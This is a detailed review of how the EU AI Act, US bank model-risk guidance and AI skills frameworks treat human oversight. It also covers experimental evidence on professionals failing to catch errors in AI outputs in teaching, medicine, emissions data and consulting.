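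The loan officer who wrote a prompt to turn payslips into a table of income probably faces lighter requirements. The Act exempts some systems used in high-risk areas if they perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk, and a recital gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The bank could try to use this exemption, but it would have to document its reasoning. If the officer extended her prompt to recommend whether to lend, the exemption would no longer apply. The two prompts might differ by a single sentence, so the bank can't expect her to notice the legal difference unless someone has explained it to her.

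When an organisation takes over as provider in this way, the original supplier stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing and validation. An integrator needs these to test a model that another company trained.

However, the supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an obvious reason to include this in their terms. A bank that changed the system anyway would take on the provider's duties without any right to the supplier's help.

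A bank that plans a high-risk use openly is better off. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose model or tool goes into it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open-source.

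### What model suppliers must tell integrators

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. Providers must prepare two sets of documents. The first describes how they trained and tested the model and gives their evaluation results, and the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request it. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, and it must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties.

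An annex lists the minimum contents of the integrators' version, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and information about the training data. The list does not include evaluation results, although a supplier would probably need them to describe a model's limitations properly. The instructions for a high-risk system, by contrast, must state the accuracy the provider measured. Under these rules, the bank would therefore receive a tested accuracy figure with a credit-scoring system it bought, but perhaps only a description with a language model.

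Closing this gap would be of limited help, because the model's supplier does not know the bank's tasks. Even if the bank had every evaluation result, it would still have to find out how often the model misses a guarantee in the bank's contracts.

Article 53 also does little for a business user, such as a bank that buys a finished chat assistant, because the information goes to companies that build AI systems. The bank's staff depend on what the assistant's maker publishes and on the training the bank provides under Article 4. Suppliers of free and open-source models need not prepare either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

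### American guidance on models in banks

American bank supervisors give much more detail on how to test a model, but only for narrow systems. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance that replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sent to supervisors as letter SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition well.

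Development should begin with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, methods and tests. The agencies consider development more than a technical exercise, so developers should also listen to the people who will use the model and to managers who question surprising results. Tests can use data from outside the training sample and from a different period. For example, the bank might train its score on loans from 2018 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023 to get some idea of how the score performs when economic conditions change.

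Validation normally comes before a model's first use and has three components. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. In outcomes analysis, they compare its estimates with what happened. If the score gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default, about 30 should default, and if 60 do, the bank should consider recalibrating the model or building a new one. Ongoing monitoring covers changes in customers, products and markets that may make a once-accurate model unreliable. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and perhaps restrict its use.

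The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The last requirement resembles the causal power that Sterz and colleagues describe. A junior analyst who correctly reports that the score underrates self-employed people has not provided effective challenge if nobody has to listen to her.

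Under the governance section, the bank should name the people responsible for each stage, from development to monitoring, and manage conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who validate them. It should also keep an inventory of its models. Internal auditors generally check whether this process is rigorous rather than repeat the validation. The section does not mention directors or senior management, although the 2011 guidance had a passage on them, so the new text is less helpful to a bank deciding what its board should understand about a credit score.

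A bank still needs to validate a model it buys, even if the seller keeps the code, data or method secret. It should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and monitor its results. A model that performs well on one task may not suit another. When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, the agencies advise it to analyse the new use and review its controls. In the EU, extending a model in this way could also change the bank's legal status under Article 25.

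The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

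The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for them through their own risk management. The chat assistant is plainly outside the scope. On a natural reading, so is the complaint sorter, because it runs on a generative language model, even though the bank can test it much like a conventional classifier. Wang and colleagues' warning about rules tied to a technology applies here. While the guidance is unenforceable, a bank has little to gain from switching technology to escape it, but such switching would become a serious problem if the agencies later made the guidance binding with the same scope.

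Some of the guidance would carry over easily to an assistant. A bank can write down the purpose of each use, keep an inventory of uses and ask independent experts to challenge them. The agencies are also concerned about aggregate risk, where several models fail together because they share data or methods. That concern may apply even more strongly here, because the bank's assistant, complaint sorter and agent could all use the same language model.

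Outcomes analysis is more difficult. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so the bank learns whether the score was right. When a contract summary leaves out a clause, the bank gets no such feedback unless someone disputes that clause years later. The bank would have to produce the right answers itself by paying people who understand contracts to read a sample of them in full.

According to the OCC's bulletin, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", which would consider banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request collects views from banks and others, so it would not in itself give banks guidance on how to validate an assistant.

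### Three frameworks for AI skills

The AI Act requires competent overseers, and the American guidance calls for experts, but neither describes in much detail what an ordinary employee should be able to do. Competence frameworks are meant to fill this gap. They are voluntary, and the evidence behind the two British ones comes largely from consulting employers and trainers.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, developed the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework* (2026), whose third version came out in March. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework & Resources*, a persona describes how someone interacts with AI at work and leads to a set of duties. Each duty requires certain competencies, which the framework breaks down into statements of knowledge, skills and behaviour. The framework also shows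 when in an AI project each competency matters and what level of proficiency it requires. An employer can therefore start from a job and work towards a training plan.

None of these components separates competencies by type of AI system, although individual statements may fit one type better than the other. According to the consultation draft of the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework*, the new version followed 12 months of work with businesses, educators and policymakers. The British government has used the framework in a £7.5 million scheme that paid half the cost of AI training for smaller firms. This use is good evidence that the framework is influential, but not that it improves checking.

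In October 2025, Skills England, a government agency, published another framework in *AI skills tools package* (Ameen, 2025). It draws on six national workshops, an expert roundtable and desk research, and sorts skills by three levels of work. People at entry level use AI mainly for their own tasks and should be able to write prompts, assess whether AI is accurate and appropriate for a task, identify bias, protect personal data and recognise when to seek help. Those at mid level guide colleagues and build AI into a team's work. They should also correct biased outputs and apply professional judgement. Managers decide how the organisation adopts AI, so they define who is accountable, monitor use, assess long-term risks and plan investment.

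The levels are cumulative, so a director should also be able to write a prompt and evaluate the answer. Ameen justifies this by saying that leaders increasingly use these tools themselves and should set an example. This makes some sense, because a director who has never caught an assistant's mistake may find it hard to judge how much time staff need for checking. But knowing how to use the assistant would not teach her to interpret the error rate of a credit score.

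The whole framework lacks that kind of skill. It centres on generative AI and lists no separate skills for narrow systems. For example, no item covers recognising that an applicant differs from the borrowers in a model's test data. The mid-level list includes building automated workflows with low-code tools, which need little or no programming, and evaluating AI-generated content, but it omits testing a workflow on a set of realistic cases before colleagues start to rely on it. This omission matters for general-purpose systems because, on Wang and colleagues' argument, such testing falls to the integrator of the model.

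The appliedAI Institute's *AI Skills Framework* starts from four purposes: using, integrating, building and framing AI. Users apply AI tools in daily work, integrators embed AI into processes, and builders design, train and maintain systems. Framing covers the policymakers, strategists and ethicists who set limits on AI and govern it. These purposes match the four roles closely but not exactly, because leaders who align AI with an organisation's strategy appear under integrating, and framing includes people outside the organisation.

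Each skill has five levels, from no familiarity to a mastery that includes guiding others. At the third level, a person can apply a skill in familiar settings, and at the fourth, they can adapt it flexibly. A loan officer who sees the same kind of score from a narrow system every day might manage with the third level, while someone who gives a general-purpose assistant a new task every day may need the fourth. The institute does not itself draw this conclusion.

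Of the three frameworks, appliedAI's comes closest to separating narrow from general-purpose systems. It lists machine learning and generative AI as separate domains, and employers can also view the skills needed for a specific AI application. However, it divides the domains by technology, so the team behind the complaint sorter would have to combine skills from both. The team needs to know how language models behave and how to run the labelled tests that are standard for a narrow classifier.

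All three frameworks sensibly tie skills to what a person does with AI, but a general framework can provide little subject knowledge. Ameen's does not yet cover specific occupations or sectors, and she acknowledges that their technical and ethical demands vary widely. An employee could therefore have every entry-level skill on the list and still miss an unusual guarantee clause because they have never learned what a normal one looks like. The employer has to combine the framework with the standards of the relevant profession.

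### Competence and oversight by role

In the table below, each entry starts with its source, or with "Inferred" if it follows only from the theory in the previous section. Only the entries from the AI Act describe legal duties, and these fall on the organisation, which acts through people in the role. The Act's entries for narrow systems are written for a high-risk use such as credit scoring. For a narrow system with a low-risk use such as sorting post, the Article 4 duty may be the only one of these that applies.

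The documented entries for narrow systems mostly cover testing a system and being able to overrule it, while more of those for general-purpose systems cover the skills of individual users and managers. Integrators of general-purpose models have to infer the most, because the only documented duty in their row applies when a new purpose makes the system high-risk.

| Role | System | Competence | Oversight duty |
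|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Narrow | Federal Reserve: modelling skill and an understanding of how the business will use the model | AI Act, Article 14: design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| Developer | General-purpose | Inferred: skill in measuring capabilities and explaining limits to integrators; for programmers who use coding agents, skill in testing code they did not write | AI Act, Article 53: inform integrators about the model's capabilities and limitations |
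| Integrator | Narrow | Federal Reserve: an understanding of a bought model's design, data and performance | Federal Reserve: validate the model before first use and monitor its results |
| Integrator | General-purpose | Inferred: skill in building a test set for each task and in testing whether the model stays within its task | AI Act, Article 25: take on the provider's duties if a new purpose makes the system high-risk. Inferred: in other cases, test each important task and repeat the test after updates |
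| Business user | Narrow | AI Act, Article 26: competence and training to oversee the system. Inferred: ability to recognise cases it was not built for | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: monitor the system and override it when necessary |
| Business user | General-purpose | Ameen: prompt writing, judging accuracy and identifying bias. Inferred: enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a wrong answer | Interface: verify outputs and refer problems to the right person. Inferred: avoid tasks whose results the user cannot check |
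| Senior manager | Narrow | Inferred: ability to interpret error rates, including those for different groups of customers | AI Act, Article 26: appoint competent overseers and give them authority and support |
| Senior manager | General-purpose | Ameen: the core skills of a user, plus strategy, investment planning and assessment of long-term risks | Ameen: define who is accountable and monitor use. Inferred: keep a list of tasks, name a tester for each important one and forbid those that nobody can check |

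## Experiments on people checking narrow systems

The AI Act does not require the people who oversee credit scoring to catch a minimum share of errors, but experiments can measure how well people correct wrong outputs. Such experiments are easiest with a narrow system, because its output is a single score, label or flag with a known right answer.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise, a list stating which parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either four parts correct and deserved an 8, or only one part correct and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, at random, that the mark came from a colleague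 and others that it came from an AI grading system, with no other difference between the two groups.

The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points out. When the mark they were shown was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points out on average under the colleague's label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the average under the colleague's label. When the mark shown was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 and 1.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, but a combined analysis confirmed that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

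In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests why harsh marks survived more often under the AI label: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The experiment gives this some support, since differences in teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh marks. But teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when it was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with Megalokonomou's explanation.

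The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but an employer has no reason, based on these results, to assume that the staff who are keenest to use technology will be the best at checking it.

Teachers had a list of the correct answers and only had to count, so this task was much easier than ordinary marking. The experiment therefore measures reluctance to overrule a mark more than inability to see that it is wrong. Much of that reluctance was unrelated to AI, because teachers also left much of the error in place when they believed a colleague had made it. Training them to be suspicious of AI would address only the extra 0.2 or 0.3 points.

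### Physicians who ignored a useful signal

People can also fail by giving a system too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians, who each read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again. The result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test they use routinely, for a randomly chosen group of physicians, and from an AI tool's prediction for the rest.

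The researchers gave both sources a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that each correctly flags 80 per cent of infected patients, and a specificity of 60 per cent, meaning that each correctly clears 60 per cent of uninfected ones. The patients were invented and had no true diagnosis, so this experiment contained no planted errors. The researchers could instead calculate how far each result ought to change a physician's estimate.

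Suppose a physician puts the probability of infection at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. A positive result is twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80 per cent against 40), so it should double the odds and raise the probability to 67 per cent. A negative result is a third as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (20 per cent against 60), so it should cut the odds to 1 to 3 and lower the probability to 25 per cent, which is a bigger change.

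A dipstick result changed physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and an AI prediction changed them by 41 per cent less. About a third of the physicians with the AI tool (34.1 per cent) barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 6.7 per cent of those with the dipstick. Those who did use the AI tool still gave its negative results too little weight, treating them as no more informative than positive ones. As a result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

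Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Danish physicians learn that a negative result on this dipstick helps to rule out infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI tool, even when they know its sensitivity and specificity. It may also have been reasonable for the physicians to discount the AI tool's prediction. The tool drew on past diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which they had already read in the case description, so giving its prediction full weight could have meant counting the same facts twice.

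A second part of the experiment makes this defence less plausible. Physicians saw three more cases, each with a dipstick result and an AI prediction. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing new. These physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the two sources were independent. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found the same two mistakes among professional radiologists, who underweighted AI predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. As a result, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

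So a general instruction to trust AI less might have helped the Greek teachers but would have made the Danish physicians worse.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Radiologists reading an image are not given the correct answer, so they have to find an error as well as be willing to correct it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

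*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) used a similar approach with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, with and without AI. In some cases, the AI flagged a harmless feature. The table shows, by experience level, how often readers assessed the mammograms correctly and how often they rated the falsely flagged brain scans as unremarkable.

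| Experience | Mammograms: correct suggestion | Mammograms: wrong suggestion | Brain scans: without AI | Brain scans: with a false AI flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare images that had correct suggestions with different images that had wrong ones, so some of the gap could be because the second set was harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. A separate study from Milan found a smaller effect. The study's image readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

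*Automation bias in action*, a newer British study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial tool and the tool's own mistakes. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from the national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

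AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in July 2026. Without AI, the median reader found 71 per cent of the cancers that the tool had missed. With AI, the figure fell to 39 per cent, and readers' eyes rested on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods. This comparison is more informative than the 2023 one because the same people read the same images both times. However, there were only ten readers, and the tool was wrong almost half the time in the test set.

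In contrast, the tool's false alarms did not make readers worse. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these healthy cases with the tool, compared with 21 per cent without it. These images were evidently difficult, since unaided readers recalled most of the women for further tests. The tool displayed a suspicion score from 0 to 100 beside each flag, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one example, the tool placed three flags on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked this mammogram without the tool, and two did so with it.

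### What experience did and did not prevent

Experience protected readers best when the system flagged something harmless. In the aneurysm study, false flags did not change how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable, although each percentage in the table rests on only 30 ratings. Inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the suspicion of cancer. An expert can examine the place a flag marks and decide that nothing is wrong there, but she has no such place to check when the system misses a tumour. The British readers had long experience and could find most of the tumours the system missed when they worked alone, yet they missed more than half of them when they used the tool.

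Experience also did little to help physicians learn from results that contradicted an AI system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an experimental drug. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision.

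They gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. They had left few patients in the first group untreated, so they had little chance to see how many would have recovered without the drug. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and physicians failed to realise this.

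The disease was fictitious, so the physicians could not have used medical knowledge to spot the wrong labels. The experiment therefore tests only whether they learn from outcomes. A loan officer has an even harder task, because she never finds out whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid.

### A tested tool in a fixed procedure

A tool can improve overall results even while making people worse at catching its errors. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) compared radiologists reading mammograms with and without an approved AI tool. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and average accuracy was higher with the tool.

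A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the tool flags 85 of the tumours and misses 15. Readers working alone find 71 per cent of the tumours. With the tool, they find 90 per cent of those it flags but only 39 per cent of those it misses, which makes about 82. The 71 and 39 per cent come from the British study, and the other figures are invented. On these assumptions, readers would find fewer tumours with the tool than without it only if it missed more than 37 of the 100.

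The best evidence on overall results comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. The radiologists did not have to decide in each case how much to check the AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this procedure found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

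The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these tumours grow after the screening, but others were already there and were missed, so interval cancers are the closest a trial can come to a count of missed cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial aimed only to show that AI support was not more than 20 per cent worse. It met that goal, because the data were compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

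Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. It cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in each group.

The trial tested the procedure as a whole, so we cannot tell from it how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught. Together they still missed about one cancer in five. Kristina Lång, who led the study, calls getting started a "rather low bar", since a hospital basically has to connect the software to its existing systems. That may be true of the installation, but a hospital that changed the risk threshold for a second reading, or dropped the second reading, could not assume that it would get the same results.

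### Detection after months of AI use

Short experiments cannot show how using a tool every day affects people's own skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies that doctors had done without AI, before and after the centres introduced it.

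According to the HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners who had never learned to work without help.

However, this was an observational study in which neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned. The analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have had fewer adenomas for other reasons. Doctors may also have used AI for the cases that worried them most, leaving easier ones for the procedures without it. In The Hospitalist, the researchers say that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. We would expect this if some of those rates had been high partly by luck. The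 researchers reply that the fall occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they see as a sign of a real change in behaviour. They also acknowledge the limits of an observational design, according to Scimex.

Even if the fall was real, doctors may not have lost skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggests that people may put less effort into their own decisions once AI is available. Doctors could restore their effort much faster than they could regain lost skill, but the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, so patients may still benefit while the system is switched on. But when the AI misses an adenoma, finding it depends on the doctor's own ability.

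### What the user of a narrow system needs

A loan officer using a credit score needs to know when it tends to be wrong, and in which direction. The Danish physicians could see accuracy figures and still misjudged the AI's negative results, so a percentage in a manual is probably not enough. They did better with the dipstick because they had learned a simple rule for it. The bank could derive similar rules from its test records, for example that a low-risk score is less reliable for self-employed applicants than for salaried ones. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians, suggested introducing users to a tool through selected test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses, but left open how best to do this.

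The officer should also write down her own judgement of the file before she sees the score. The British readers could find most of the cancers that the tool missed when they worked without it, but they missed many of these once they could see its output. A written first judgement would preserve such findings. She should still consult the score afterwards, because the same readers handled false alarms better with the tool than without it. None of these experiments compared a separate first judgement with immediate access to the output, so this advice is an inference. The extra step also takes time, and a bank might reserve it for loans where a mistake would be expensive.

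The case for regular practice without the tool is weaker, because it rests largely on the colonoscopy study. But practice is easy to organise for a narrow system. The bank has old loan files with known outcomes, so it can hide the score in some and insert a wrong score in others. The first set would show whether officers' own judgement is getting worse, and the second would show how often they notice a wrong score.

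## Experiments on people checking general-purpose systems

A bank knows the outcomes of its old loans, but it has no similar record of correct answers for a chat assistant's text. To test how well people check such text, researchers have to plant errors in it and get experts to establish the correct answers.

### Trained physicians and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received the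 recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the estimated gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

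These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the second group also got 90.5 per cent of those cases right, it must have got only about 62 per cent of the others right. That figure is not quite a detection rate, because some physicians may have reached the right diagnosis without looking at the recommendation.

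Nobody in the trial worked without the model, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between the groups came from physicians being misled. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 70 per cent of the three altered cases correctly, for example, then the flawed advice lowered their score by about 8 points, and the rest of the gap came from the good advice given to the other group. The trial also had no untrained group. Twenty hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but they might have done worse without it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested an additional aid on 72 AI-trained physicians.

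The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 participants, but the results cover 44. Including the other six could noticeably change an average.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from an accurate language model, much as the Danish physicians made too little use of an AI prediction. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with conventional resources as an aid to diagnosis in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The article also notes that most randomised studies of such tools have used written cases or structured tasks, so they reveal little about live consultations.

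*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a trial with real patients. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers also found no significant difference in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's text. However, comparing notes cannot show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

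### Misread digits and misunderstood rules

The Pakistani trial gives one average for all its planted errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, compared different kinds of error. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants had to say whether it was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 its purchased electricity and Scope 3 other indirect emissions.)

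The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand but modelled the errors on ones language models had made when extracting the same kind of data. The technique is therefore general-purpose, but the task is fixed, like that of the bank's complaint sorter. Experts had already established the right answers, and every participant saw on-screen rules for a valid figure, including that it had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes.

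Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of errors where the suggestion gave a real figure from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot.

Participants rejected fewer of these conceptual errors than they would have by tossing a coin, so they were not just guessing. The wrong figures evidently looked right to them. Another suggestion, for the technology company BlackBerry, was correct, but recognising this required knowing two different ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. More suspicion would have helped participants reject the wrong figures but made them less likely to accept the correct one, whereas knowledge of emissions accounting would have helped with both.

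Adding reviewers would not easily replace that knowledge. If two reviewers each caught 31 per cent of conceptual errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 52 per cent. But two reviewers who misunderstand the rules will tend to miss the same errors, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, the researchers did not try to change these attitudes, so the results do not show that making staff more sceptical would make them more accurate. The other participants, who had not taken the survey, performed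 much like those most favourable to AI.

Motivation seems to have mattered less. The researchers offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already trying hard and that the task limited them, although they say the bonus may have been too small.

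They also asked half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. The drop in rejections supports Sterz and colleagues' warning that extra work after an override can discourage people from objecting, although the effect was small in a task that took only a few minutes.

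Applying the exact percentages to an office would be risky. The participants were not specialists, and more than half of the suggestions that counted towards their results were wrong. No group read the tables without suggestions, so we also don't know how many people would have made the same conceptual errors unaided.

### The consultants' experiment of 2023

In both of these studies, researchers set the task and planted the errors. People who use a chat assistant at work must also decide whether a task suits it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on this problem with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, run when GPT-4 was new. A third of the consultants worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

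About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could give useful answers to these tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without AI. Their work was also rated higher for quality, averaging 5.7 and 5.9 out of 10 in the two AI groups, compared with 4.4 in the group without AI.

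The others had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who had also received the introduction. The introduction did not improve accuracy, but the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the introduction did harm.

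Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failure to over-reliance. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the point in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow it. The time they spent on the case is consistent with this explanation. Consultants without AI spent about 38 minutes, those with GPT-4 spent 31, and those with the introduction spent 26.

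A manager reading the finished advice might not have noticed the problem, because good writing was a poor sign that the analysis had been done properly. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 received ratings about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than those without it.

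The brand case was a single task, chosen by the researchers because GPT-4 struggled with it. It shows what can happen when the model is wrong, but not how often the model is wrong in consulting work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also say that a new model may be able to do any given task that earlier models could not.

The accuracy figures from 2023 are a poor guide to today's assistants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports large gains on tests that people have rerun with newer models. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce research results, the best score rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 78 per cent with a model from late 2025. A current model might well solve the brand case, although no rerun of it seems to be available.

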